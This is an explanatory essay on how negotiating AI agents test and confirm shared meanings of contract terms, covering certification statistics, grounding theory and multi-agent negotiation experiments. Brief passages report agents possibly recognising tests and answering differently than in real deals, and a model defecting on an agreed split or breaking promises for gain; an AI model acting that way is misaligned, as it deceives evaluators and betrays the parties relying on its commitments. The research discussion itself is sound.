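A few clean comparisons prove little, because two agents that contradict each other on one event in ten will often get through the first five without doing so. The procedure therefore uses the Wilson upper bound, a standard estimate of how high the true rate could plausibly be given the sample:

*u* = [*p* + *z*²/2*k* + *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k* + *z*²/4*k*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*k*)

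Here *p* is the observed rate, *c*/*k*, and *z* depends on the confidence level. Suppose the firms tolerate contradictions on 5% of events and want 95% confidence, so *z* is 1.645. If the agents never contradict each other, the formula reduces to *z*²/(*k* + *z*²), which drops below 5% once there are 52 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the term passes if there is one contradiction, which gives a bound of about 4.4%, but fails if there are two, which give about 5.9%.

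If a fifth of the events are orders that leave by Friday but arrive after it, the two agents will contradict each other about 20 times in 100. The bound is then about 27%, so "delivered by Friday" fails by a wide margin. The agents could test "at the buyer's warehouse by Friday" instead.

The Wilson bound is approximate. Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021), in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, point out that it sometimes covers the true rate less often than the stated confidence level, while the exact Clopper-Pearson bound never does. If the agents differ on a term in just over 5% of cases, the term still has about a 6.9% chance (0.95⁵²) of passing 52 comparisons without a mismatch, when the firms meant to allow such a term at most a 5% chance of passing. The exact bound requires 59 comparisons without a mismatch instead of 52.

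| Contradictions allowed | Comparisons needed, Wilson | Comparisons needed, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 59 |
| 1 | 87 | 93 |
| 2 | 118 | 124 |

Seven extra events are a small price, so there seems little reason not to use the exact bound.

A more serious problem is the meaning of "95%". Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that a certified term's true rate is within the tolerance with a probability of at least 95%. But the method can only ensure that a term outside the tolerance will rarely pass. Suppose two agents test 100 terms, 90 of which have a true rate just over 5% and ten of which never cause a contradiction. All ten good terms pass 52 comparisons, and so do about six of the 90, so more than a third of the certified terms are outside the tolerance. The harm is limited because these terms are only just outside it. A term with a true rate of 10% would pass 52 comparisons only 0.4%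 of the time.

The two sides also have to fix the number of events before they start. If they keep adding events after a contradiction until the bound drops, or keep retrying a failed term on new samples, a bad term gets more chances to pass. For example, a term with a true contradiction rate just over 5% would pass at least one of ten tests about half the time, even if each test required 52 comparisons without a contradiction.

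### What the experiments found

Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated two agents with a vocabulary of six colour words. Each run had 1,000 events, 400 for the test and 600 for measuring disagreement afterwards. The test used a 5% tolerance and 95% confidence. To imitate the unreliability of real models, they made 5% of verdicts neutral and reversed 1% of the rest.

| How the agents differed | Disagreement, all terms | Disagreement, certified terms | Average terms certified, out of six |
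|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Moderate drift: one agent differs on some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| High divergence: unrelated policies | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

Schoenegger and colleagues report that certification cut disagreement by 72% to 96%. The 96% comes from the high-divergence condition, where 95 of 100 runs certified no term. That is the right result for agents with nothing in common, but it makes the 96% less impressive, because the agents usually had no terms left to disagree about.

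The first row deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Those two agents had identical policies, yet the test rejected more than a third of their vocabulary on average. If each agent makes a mistake 1% of the time, they contradict each other on about 2% of events, so only 35% of runs of 52 comparisons contain no contradictions. Using larger samples and allowing a few contradictions would keep more good terms. With 118 comparisons and two contradictions allowed, the same term would pass 58% of the time.

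The second experiment used real language models. Schoenegger and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for content moderation. Each version learned from 150 examples, with labels distributed differently so that the two would develop different policies. They shared six terms, *harmful*, *misleading*, *sensitive*, *spam*, *benign* and *escalate*. The researchers wrote 300 scenarios, set aside 120 for the test, and allowed a contradiction rate of up to 6% for each term. Only *benign*, with no contradictions, and *sensitive*, with 2%, passed. On 50 new scenarios, the models disagreed 5.3% of the time using all six terms and 2.6% using the two that passed, a reduction of 51%.

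This shows that the procedure runs on language models, but it is weak evidence of how well it works. Two terms and 50 scenarios allow at most 100 comparisons, so 2.6% is no more than two or three contradictions. The moderators also could no longer use *harmful*, *spam* and *escalate*, the words they would most need. Two agents limited to "benign" and "sensitive" will agree more because they have fewer terms to disagree about.

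Evidence from larger models suggests that disagreements cluster around particular terms, as a term-by-term test requires. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave several current models the same written policy from the social network Bluesky. The models usually chose the same label, but Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 often treated posts as acceptable when Google's Gemma 4 labelled them "rude". Gemma tended to cite the policy's definition of rudeness, while Qwen tended to cite its exceptions.

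### Choosing the events

The bound describes only the mix of events in the sample. Suppose the two sides draw their sample from the buyer's past orders, 3% of which left by Friday but arrived later. The agents will contradict each other on about 3% of events, and with a large enough sample the test will almost certainly certify "delivered by Friday". The certificate will be accurate, but the firms will still disagree about all of those late orders.

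Overall agreement can mislead when a term rarely applies, as with "unsafe" on Bluesky. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% unsafe, and the platform's own system caught only 12% of those. If the researchers and the system had been two agents testing the word, they would have disagreed on fewer than 3% of posts. The word would have passed at a 5% tolerance even though the system missed most of the posts the researchers called unsafe. Counting only the posts that at least one side called unsafe would have exposed the problem.

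Agents can also agree without judging the cases at all. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, asked 15 older models whether an insurance policy covered the loss in each of 138 scenarios. Two small versions of Meta's Llama answered "covered" every time, so they would have passed the test with no contradictions. A sample therefore needs some events where the right answer is clearly yes and some where it is clearly no, as well as difficult ones.

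The same study found that models' judgments depended heavily on wording. The researchers asked each question in nine ways, some of them awkward double negatives, and the model's judgment stayed the same across all nine in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Current models are probably steadier, but both agents should at least get the same wording. Fifty-two descriptions of the same late order are also much closer to one comparison than to 52, because the answers are correlated. For this reason, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, writes six paraphrases of each question and treats them as one independent observation.

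Kaplan also compares a model with itself before comparing it with anything else, which would be a useful first step here. He cites a study in which the same version of GPT-3.5 disagreed with its own earlier answer 2.8% of the time, and the same version of GPT-4 did so 7.0% of the time. An agent that contradicts itself on 7% of events will usually fail a test that allows 5% disagreement, even against its own copy, and the two sides would be wrong to blame a difference in meaning.

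The way the two sides describe an event can give away the answer. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) had one model turn the eligibility rules for clinical trials into a formal specification and another write a program from the same rules, and used software to check whether they matched. When both models received a list of facts already extracted from the text, the specification and program matched at the first attempt in 50 of 52 documents. Maji did not count this as agreement, because the models had had no chance to disagree. The description "the goods were delivered on Thursday" has the same fault. It should instead give the times at which the goods left one warehouse and reached the other, and let the agents decide whether the goods were "delivered".

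Testing a term on sample cases won't reveal a disagreement if the sample leaves out the case on which the agents differ. Two cotton traders who tested "ex 'Peerless' from Bombay" on a hundred voyages of one ship would have concluded that they used the phrase alike. They might have done better if each had added the delivery they expected to the sample. If the buyers' account is right, this would have revealed the second ship of the same name before anyone signed.

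### From single terms to a whole contract

The guarantee applies to each term separately, and a contract has many. If an agreement uses twelve certified terms, and the agents have an independent 5% chance of diverging on each in a given deal, the probability of at least one divergence is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Independence is a guess, and the probability could be as low as 5% if the same odd events make the agents diverge on all twelve terms, or as high as 60% if they never diverge on more than one term in the same deal.

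To hold the whole contract to 5%, each of the twelve terms would need a true rate of about 0.43% or less. With an exact bound, this takes 701 clean comparisons per term, or 8,412 in all. The comparisons needed per term grow roughly in proportion to the number of terms, so the total grows roughly with the square of that number. Dropping terms is therefore an efficient way to make a contract safer.

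Agents can also certify words separately and still disagree about a phrase that combines them. Schoenegger and colleagues give the example of two agents that agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk". Maji's experiment suggests that models with a shared vocabulary can still often disagree about rules. The models had to use a fixed list of variable names, yet when each read the raw text, two copies of GPT-4.1-mini matched on only 59.3% of the documents that could be evaluated, and the newest pair, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, matched on 34.4%. Part of the disagreement must come from the instructions, since one model had to read literally and the other had to infer clinical intent, but two agents with private mandates may well differ in the same way. Agents that have certified their terms therefore still need to test the finished draft on cases.

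### When meanings change

A certificate can go out of date without either side noticing. Kaplan notes that providers update models under unchanged names, so a firm may be running a different model from the one it tested. A new line in an agent's mandate could also make the certificate out of date.

Schoenegger and colleagues propose recertification, which means repeating the test on recent events at set intervals and removing any term that no longer passes. In a 50-period simulation, they changed one agent's use of a term in the tenth period. Without recertification, disagreement on the certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Recertification brought it back to about 2%, but the certified core shrank from 4.4 terms to 3.5.

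Schoenegger and colleagues propose renegotiation to recover lost terms. The agent with more decided verdicts for a term counts as more entrenched, the other agent adopts its usage, and both retake the test on new events. This brought the core back to 4.0 terms in the simulation. They call it a sketch, and it would need a good deal of work before two firms could use it. A long record of verdicts shows that an agent is used to a meaning, but gives the other firm no reason to accept it. If "delivered" comes to mean dispatched, the buyer bears the risk of a slow carrier, and its agent may have no authority to agree to that.

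### Whether the agents answer honestly

The guarantee depends on agents answering in the test as they would in a deal. Schoenegger and colleagues thought that to cheat, an agent would have to recognise the test, work out how its answers affected later access, keep up the pretence and then switch back, and that this was probably beyond the models of February 2026. Models can manage the first step, however. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that twelve models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with scores of 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They did not measure whether the models would act differently when they recognised a test.

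Even an honest agent may interpret a term differently in a test than in a real deal. Asked about an imaginary order, a supplier's agent may give the textbook meaning of "delivered". If a real order is running late and the agent has been told to avoid penalties, it may decide that goods count as delivered once they are dispatched. It would help to mix test questions into ordinary business at random times, and to hide each agent's verdicts until both have answered so that neither can copy the other.

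### When the test is worth its cost

The verdicts are cheap. Majumdar and colleagues paid $17 to $63 for GPT-5.6 to judge 4,000 posts, many with images, or about half a cent to one and a half cents each. At that rate, testing twelve terms on 59 events with two agents would cost roughly $6 to $22. Holding disagreement across the whole contract to 5% would cost about $70 to $265.

Finding suitable events and getting the other firm to take part will usually take more effort. Both firms must also test their agents with the real mandates loaded, and a supplier may not want competitors to see on a public ledger how it interprets its own terms. The effort makes sense when the same few terms will govern many deals, as they would for the procurement agent with 12,000 transactions in a weekend, or when a single difference in interpretation would be very expensive. For one order of 2,000 units, the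 buyer's agent would do better to ask whether a unit is a single item or a pack.

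## Asking, confirming and correcting during the negotiation

The buyer's agent can ask about units in one message, but it then has to decide whether the reply is enough evidence that the two sides understand each other. People make this judgement in conversation all the time without noticing, and the theory of grounding breaks it into steps that an agent could follow.

### How people establish that they have understood each other

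In Clark and Brennan's model, a contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, A presents an utterance to B. In the acceptance phase, B gives evidence that she believes she understands it, and A registers that evidence. In one recorded exchange they cite, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and answers no only after he says yes. Under the model, he hasn't succeeded in asking her the question until she shows that she has understood it.

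After A speaks, B may not have noticed, may have noticed without hearing the words, may have heard the words correctly without understanding what A meant, or may have understood. Messages between software agents normally arrive intact, so nearly all the risk is that B receives the right words but misunderstands them. Clark and Brennan give an example from the Marx Brothers, in which Groucho tries to introduce someone by saying "I want you to meet Mr. Jones", and Chico asks where he should meet him.

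Clark and Brennan use the term "grounding criterion" for the level of understanding that is good enough for the purpose. It should be higher for an order of 2,000 units than for a $12 lamp. The two sides may set it differently. A father teaching his five-year-old a game, for example, may go on testing the boy long after the boy thinks he has understood. In a deal, the agent with the lower standard will be ready to close first, and the other has to keep asking questions.

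To meet the standard, people look for positive evidence of understanding, because the absence of complaints isn't enough. This evidence usually takes one of three forms: an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", continued attention, or a relevant next turn, such as an answer that fits the question. If every "yes, I understand" needed its own confirmation, a conversation could never end. A relevant next turn avoids this by showing understanding and moving the conversation on at the same time.

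People also try to minimise the total work both sides do, which is called the principle of least collaborative effort. A speaker may therefore offer a rough description in a questioning tone and let the listener correct it. How much effort a technique takes depends on the medium. In email, people can reread and revise messages, but they can't hear a doubtful tone or see a puzzled face. Agents that exchange text have the same limits, but they can add another sentence with almost no effort. People skip confirmations partly because confirming is tedious, and agents that learned from human conversation may have picked up the habit without having that reason for it.

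### Why "Agreed" is weak evidence

Suppose the buyer's agent proposes "2,000 units, delivered by Friday, returns within 30 days", and the supplier's agent replies "Agreed". The supplier's agent would write this whether it counted single items or packs of ten. In terms of probability, the odds that the two agents share a reading change as follows:

odds after the reply = odds before × P(reply if the readings match) / P(reply if they differ)

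For "Agreed" the fraction is about 1, so a 50% probability that the two agents' readings match stays at 50%. If the reply is instead "That's 200 packs of ten, so 2,000 single items", and an agent with the matching reading is 19 times as likely to write this as one with the other reading, the probability rises from 50% to 95%. The 19 is invented, but a reply like this clearly makes a match more likely.

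| Reply from the supplier's agent | Evidence about "units" |
|---|---|
| "Agreed" | None, because it fits both readings |
| "Confirmed: 2,000 units, delivered by Friday, returns within 30 days" | The words arrived correctly |
| "Confirmed: 200 packs of ten" | The agent counts single items, as the buyer does |
| "Confirmed. We'll need lorries for 20,000 items" | The agent counts packs, so there is a misunderstanding to repair |

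The last reply is a relevant next turn. The supplier's agent wasn't trying to explain its interpretation, but its plans for the lorries revealed it.

Clark and Brennan describe how people repeat words to check them exactly, and offer another description to check who or what someone is talking about. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number word for word more than 70% of the time, because they needed the exact digits. But when one speaker mentions "that young gentleman from the park", the other asks whether the first speaker means Joe Wright. An agent should likewise repeat a bank account number exactly, but reword the terms "units" and "delivered".

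Rewording fails if the new words have the same ambiguity. "We'll get the order out to you by Friday" is no clearer than "delivered by Friday". A better restatement uses things both sides can count or time, such as the number of single items and the hour they reach the buyer's warehouse. The buyer's agent then has to check that restatement against what it wants. If it answers "Great!" without checking, the misunderstanding may remain even though the text is no longer ambiguous.

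### Whether models ask

*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison in which language models were 77.5% less likely than people to use grounding acts, such as asking for clarification, and often presumed common ground instead. Su and Cardie's *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) suggests that failing to notice ambiguity isn't the main reason. Models often recognised ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous, but when simply asked to answer them, they overwhelmingly picked an interpretation and answered. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask.

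Models also differ a great deal in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models underspecified office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 asked, its first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions. By that point in a negotiation, it could already have accepted the term it was asking about.

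The best recent evidence on what prompts an agent to ask a question comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*. They made six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks, with the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted them in four agent programs, for a total of 20,160 runs. Unclear goals reduced the task completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints reduced it by only 2.1 points, but cut compliance with the intended constraints by 73.0 points. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since in half of these versions the agent was never told the rule it had to obey.

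Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked something with the average result for the complete version of the task. By this estimate, answers would allow agents to complete much of the unfinished work, but most of the constraint violations would remain. Because the estimate gives every question a full answer, most of those remaining violations must come from runs in which the agent asked nothing. Agents apparently ask when they can't continue. They can continue without clarifying a term like "delivered by Friday", so they probably won't ask about it.

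In these studies, agents put questions to a user, and they might treat the other side of a deal differently. *Is That Clear?* (2026) suggests that clarifying questions can also have a drawback, because people who answer them may feel better understood and check the assistant's work less, even when errors remain.

### Whether more conversation helps

*MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents understand each other better when they have more turns to talk. In its games, two players see different information and must combine it. Each player had 128 tokens, or word fragments, to use over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. More turns rarely helped, though they should at least have done no harm, because players could ignore the extra ones. In games where one player described a picture and the other had to find it, accuracy fell as the number of turns grew, mainly because the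 players stopped early. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four turns on average in one of these games when it could use 16.

In another game, each player had a list of people with five details about each, and the pair had to find the one person on both lists. One player mentioned an Isabella who was a Leo, worked at Tesla and liked Miles Davis. The other declared a match without asking about the fifth detail, her allergy. The answer was right, but Eisenstein and colleagues call it lucky. Two agents take the same risk when they close a deal in "units" without confirming what the word means.

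In a chess game, the players accepted correct proposals far more often than wrong ones, so they weren't simply too agreeable. People playing a similar picture game succeeded 86% to 91% of the time and used about 60 words between them, although they spoke aloud, had no word limit and played under somewhat different rules.

Agents do better on easier tasks. In *AsymPuzl*, by Cadet, Koh and Chin (2025), one agent is given the order of some shapes and the other is given their colours. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 solved all 30 puzzles at every size, usually by sharing all their information in the first two turns. Without feedback, GPT-4o solved only 43.3% of the five-piece puzzles. In one failed exchange, it asked its partner to confirm that a mapping matched, although the partner could not see the mapping.

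Disclosing all the information works when it fits in one message and both sides use the words in the same way. Nobody needed to ask what "blue" or "square" meant. But the supplier's agent could disclose its whole price list and still leave the buyer's agent wrong about what "units" meant if the list didn't define the word.

Instructions to check can help. Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, had pairs of GPT-4o agents solve four kinds of puzzle, and wrote an instruction for each common failure, such as not verifying what the partner had said. Success rose from 60.5% to 70.5%. GPT-4o is a very old model by now, but Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, found a similar benefit across eleven models, some of them much newer. They split up tasks that one model could handle alone and measured how much worse two copies did. The weakest models lost about half of their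 solo success, and stronger models lost less. Four things distinguished the successful pairs:

- They made only claims that they could trace to something one of them had been given.
- They asked each other specific factual questions.
- They wrote out the combined facts before settling on an answer.
- The agent that received the answer worked it out again before accepting it.

Prompting the agents to do all four closed a substantial part of the gap. However, the partners in these tasks had the same goal, while a buyer and a supplier have goals that only partly overlap.

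### A negotiation game with two of every project

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, built a game closer to commerce. Two agents buy from a common pool of, for example, 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold. Each has a budget of 18, and wood costs 1, stone 1.5 and gold 3. Each also has three private projects that turn resources into points. One project might need 1 stone and 5 wood and earn 9 points each time it is completed. Each agent can send up to five messages before they submit their purchases. If together they ask for more of any resource than the pool holds, which the paper calls an overdraw, both score nothing for the round.

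Each game runs for four rounds. Yao and colleagues varied how far the agents' interests clashed, using the ratio *M*/(*V*₁ + *V*₂), where *M* is the most the two can earn jointly and *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the most each could earn with the pool to itself. At a ratio of 1 both can get everything they want, and at 0.5 they can together get only half of it. The researchers also varied whether an agent kept the same partner or met one whose memory had been wiped, and whether the projects changed between rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played copies of themselves and each other. With ten games for each combination, there were 720 games and 2,880 rounds.

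The game also contains an ambiguity much like that of the two ships named Peerless. Both agents have projects called project_a, project_b and project_c, but each name refers to a different project for each agent. The instructions told each agent that the other had its own projects with different requirements. Even so, in one game an agent said that project_c required two stone, and its partner replied that project_c needed five gold, "not stone". Each treated its own description as the correct one, and they never worked out that there were two projects of that name.

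Another pair repaired its misunderstanding. One agent suggested that its partner run project_b with 2 gold and 3 wood. The partner replied that there might be "some confusion about project requirements", explained that its own project_b needed 1 gold and 6 wood, and proposed new quantities. The first agent accepted, and they reached the best joint outcome. This partner explained what project_b meant for it and how the deal should change, whereas the other pair only contradicted each other.

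### What talk and full information changed

Yao and colleagues used three comparisons to find out where the pairs went wrong. First, they kept only scenarios that every model had solved alone, on its first attempt, with full information. The pairs therefore probably didn't fail because the arithmetic was too hard, though a model that solves a problem once may not always solve it.

Second, they had copies of each model play without talking. The next table shows how much of the best possible joint reward these pairs earned, compared with pairs that could talk.

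| Ratio | Without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (sharp conflict) | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| 1.0 (no conflict) | 56.8% | 87.2% |

Talk clearly helped, but 15.7% of rounds across the main 720 games still ended in an overdraw. A language model read every transcript and labelled what had happened, and it could give a round more than one label. It found that agents understood the task differently in 21.4% of rounds, abandoned agreements in 17.1%, and recovered from a misalignment in 23.8%.

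The agents' understandings differed in 38.8% of the overdrawn rounds, but also in 17.1% of the rounds that reached the best joint outcome. Language models, like Kondylidis and colleagues' simple learners, can therefore succeed without a shared understanding.

In the third comparison, the two agents saw each other's projects before they talked. Yao and colleagues tried this with Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini over 120 games.

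| Measure | Projects private | Projects visible to both |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with mismatched pictures | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with an abandoned agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Rounds that ended in an overdraw | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Share of the best joint reward earned | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds that reached the best joint outcome | 52.9% | 50.0% |

The fall from 37.5% to 1.0% is large but not very surprising, because the label mostly concerns beliefs about projects and rules, and two agents that see both lists can hardly disagree about what project_c needs. The second row matters more for a contract. About one round in seven still contained a broken commitment even when the agents knew each other's needs, so removing the misunderstanding did not improve follow-through.

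### Four ways the pairs failed

Yao and colleagues sort the failures into four kinds, one of which is a lack of shared history. When the partner's memory was wiped every round, the share of rounds with the best joint outcome fell by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better in that condition. It more often used all its messages before deciding, which may have made up for what its partner had forgotten.

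The second is stubborn anchoring, where the agents stick to an early plan that they could improve. In games where the projects stayed the same, the agents repeated exactly the same purchases after 29.2% of rounds with a valid but inferior outcome. Full information raised the rate from 23.1% to 46.7%, perhaps because an early plan looked safer when both sides could see that it worked.

The third is a habit of splitting resources equally. Both agents took the same amount of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and in nearly half of those they missed a better outcome. Giving each agent five stone is wasteful if one project needs six and the other needs one, even though it sounds fair.

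The fourth is a failure to connect an agreement with the action that should follow, which the paper calls a referential binding failure. In one game, an agent proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave its partner 8 stone and 2 wood. The partner, GPT-5 mini, accepted, repeated its own quantities and submitted them. This split would have let each agent run one project for 9 points. But the first agent then recalculated its purchase, noticed that 10 wood would let it run its project twice, and asked for 10. The two requests added up to 12 wood when the pool held only 10, so both agents scored nothing.

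Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia" and write that the agent didn't refer to the agreement in its private reasoning. That seems slightly too strong, because the agent assumed that its partner had taken "around 5-8 stone as discussed". It remembered something about the stone but lost track of the wood. GPT-5 mini had done its part correctly by restating the numbers and checking that they added up. Restating the deal gave both agents the same understanding of it when they made it, but couldn't make the other agent look at it again before buying.

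### Misunderstanding and its lookalikes

Only some of these failures are misunderstandings. Agents that understand each other perfectly well can still bargain badly and settle on an equal split. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) describes a car sale in which the buyer offered a concession on the down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller answered by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Both offers were clear, but they conflicted over the allowance. The agents in that study generally built fairly accurate pictures of each other but still didn't reach clearly more efficient deals.

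An agent may also promise something it can't do, such as acting at a time when it won't be running. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies such promises and cites work in which models broke public promises for gain. The next table uses an example in which the buyer wants 2,000 single items. It separates these cases by what the supplier's agent would say the deal requires if it answered honestly.

| Case | Its view when the deal closes | Its view on shipping day | What it does |
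|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | 2,000 packs | 2,000 packs | Sends 2,000 packs |
| Forgetting | 2,000 single items | Something else | Sends the wrong quantity |
| Defection | 2,000 single items | 2,000 single items | Sends fewer because it pays |
| Inability | 2,000 single items | 2,000 single items | Tries and fails |
| Hard bargaining | No quantity agreed yet | | Keeps negotiating |

A buyer who sees only what reaches the warehouse may be unable to tell the first four apart. Yao and colleagues could read the agents' private reasoning, which a buyer can't, and they still list separating misunderstanding from deliberate defection as future work. In another of their games, Qwen proposed taking 6 stone, waited until its partner had submitted an order for the other 4, and then took all 10. Qwen reasoned that this was "much better than splitting stone", which looks like defection. But it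 also assumed that its partner could still get its stone, which was impossible, and Qwen ended up with nothing.

The label for abandoned agreements is also broader than its name suggests, because it includes cases where an agent writes that it is "leaning toward" a resource and then buys something else without warning. A partner might reasonably plan around such a hint, but few buyers would consider it an agreement. The 17.1% figure therefore overestimates how often agents break firm agreements.

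The labels are only moderately reliable. Yao and colleagues checked them against human labels on 40 rounds using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.63 for abandoned agreements, 0.53 for mismatched pictures and 0.30 for recovery. The model labelled recovery in 40% of those rounds, compared with 15% in the human labels, so the overall figure of 23.8% may be much too high. The overdraw rate doesn't have this problem, since the game calculates it.

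### Whether unlike models understand each other less

An agent that meets a different model might be expected to have more trouble than one that meets its copy. In Yao and colleagues' game, mixed pairs often did better, particularly when the agents' interests clashed most. These are the results at a ratio of 0.5:

| Pair | Overdraw | Share of best joint reward | Rounds with best joint outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
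| Two GPT-5 mini | 22.7% | 68.2% | 38.4% |
| Two Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% | 63.7% | 27.5% |
| Two Qwen 3.5 Flash | 38.8% | 56.8% | 32.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 10.6% | 79.8% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 16.9% | 74.0% | 31.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 63.8% | 21.9% |

The advantage of mixed pairs in the resource game counts against the idea that different models are bound to misunderstand each other more. Copies of the same model may interfere with each other because they reason alike and reach for the same resource at the same moment. Sun and colleagues also found that mixed pairs performed closer to their stronger member than to the average of the two. But the advantage in the resource game was limited to overdraws and total reward, and no mixed pair reached the best joint outcome as often as two copies of GPT-5 mini did. When the agents' interests were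 compatible, a weaker model tended to lower its partner's performance.

The higher scores also don't show that mixed pairs understood each other better. GPT-5 mini and Qwen earned more together under sharp conflict than either did with its copy, yet their understandings didn't match in 37.5% of rounds. If that figure covers all 480 of their rounds in the main experiment, the rate for the other five pairs together was about 18%. One pair isn't enough to show whether mixed pairs understand each other better or worse, and Qwen may have caused the mismatches. The game also fixed what "wood" and "10" meant, so different models had little to interpret differently apart from the project names, whereas a contract would give them much more.

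All three models are well behind today's best. Yao and colleagues didn't test flagship models, and nobody seems to have published a newer run of the game. The exact rates are probably out of date. In a separate test by Yao and colleagues, two copies of Qwen 3.6 Plus reached the best joint outcome in 79.2% of rounds when interests were compatible, compared with 43.8% for Qwen 3.5 Flash, and Sun and colleagues found smaller losses in stronger models. AM-Bench gives some reason to think that the habit of pressing on without asking has persisted.

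### Where in the process to intervene

*When Plans Collide*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes a very similar game and divides the same kind of trouble into stages, following the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on shared intention. The agents first have to learn what the other needs, then commit to one joint plan instead of two parallel ones, and finally follow it. In the first stage agents disclosed too little, in the second they anchored on uninformed proposals, and in the third they dropped plans they had agreed on.

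The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. Yao and colleagues stress that more information didn't lead to the best outcomes more often, while *When Plans Collide* treats low disclosure as the first failure because it leaves too little information for the planning that follows. The two views are compatible if disclosure is necessary but not sufficient. If so, it makes sense to fix the stages in order, since an agent that faithfully carries out a plan based on the wrong meaning of "units" will still send the wrong goods.

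In a small trial, Yao and colleagues told Qwen and Sonnet to share their projects at the beginning of each round. Overdraws fell from 28.7% to 17.5%, and the rate of best joint outcomes rose from 20.7% to 28.8%. When they told the agents to reason about the other side's goals instead, the rate of best joint outcomes dropped to 16.3%. With only 20 games, these numbers are rough, but they suggest that agents do better to start by telling and asking than by guessing.

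The following order of moves puts the findings together for the running example. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **State the purpose.** The buyer's agent writes that its principal needs 2,000 single items on the shelves for a sale on Saturday. The supplier's agent can now see that a Friday dispatch might be useless, even if it had never wondered about "delivered". The buyer's agent doesn't have to reveal the highest price it would pay.
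2. **Ask about every term that could bend.** These include any quantity, deadline or cost that a reasonable trader could count in more than one way. The question can be a concrete case: "If the goods leave on Friday and reach us on Monday, are they late?" It is best to ask before the price is fixed, while neither side has much to gain from a convenient answer.
3. **Restate the deal in other words.** Each agent describes what its own side will do, because its own reading will guide its actions. The supplier's agent writes that 200 packs of ten will reach the buyer's warehouse by 5 p.m. on Friday. The buyer's agent writes that any returns will leave its warehouse within 30 days of that arrival.
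4. **Confirm the restatement.** Each agent checks the other's description against its mandate and accepts it item by item, or corrects it and asks for a new one. The accepted wording then replaces "units" and "delivered" in the deal, so that nobody goes back to the looser terms.
5. **Carry the commitment into the action.** The accepted wording goes into the instructions that the agent reads when it places or ships the order, because an agent may not look back through the conversation. Just before acting, it compares the planned shipment with that wording, line by line. If they differ, it stops and tells the other side before anything leaves the warehouse.

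## How agents build shared usage over repeated dealings

Once the buyer's agent and the supplier's agent have settled that a unit is a single item, they shouldn't have to settle it again with every order. People who deal with each other repeatedly build shared usage, which makes each new conversation shorter and safer. AI agents may be able to do this too, if they keep some memory of earlier dealings and both draw the same conclusions from it.

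### How people settle on a name

Psychologists study this process with repeated reference games, in which two people talk several times about the same objects, usually ones with no obvious names. In a well-known 1986 version, Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs used tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes. One player, the director, described the figures in a given order, and the other, the matcher, tried to put an identical set in the same order. They then repeated the task with the same figures in a different order.

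Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, ran a close copy of this task with pictures of baskets. One pair of people tried several descriptions of a basket in the first two rounds and had settled on "scary rodent" by the third. Another pair could refer to a difficult basket as "the one we worked hard on last time", which would not tell a third person which basket they meant. Psychologists call such a temporary understanding between two people a conceptual pact, to distinguish it from a convention, which a whole community knows.

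In *From partners to populations* (2021), Robert Hawkins and colleagues explain how pacts between partners can grow into a community's conventions. On their account, people start out unsure what a partner takes words to mean, learn from how that partner uses them, and apply part of what they learned to new partners. The model is hierarchical because it represents people's beliefs at two levels, about each partner and about the community the partners come from.

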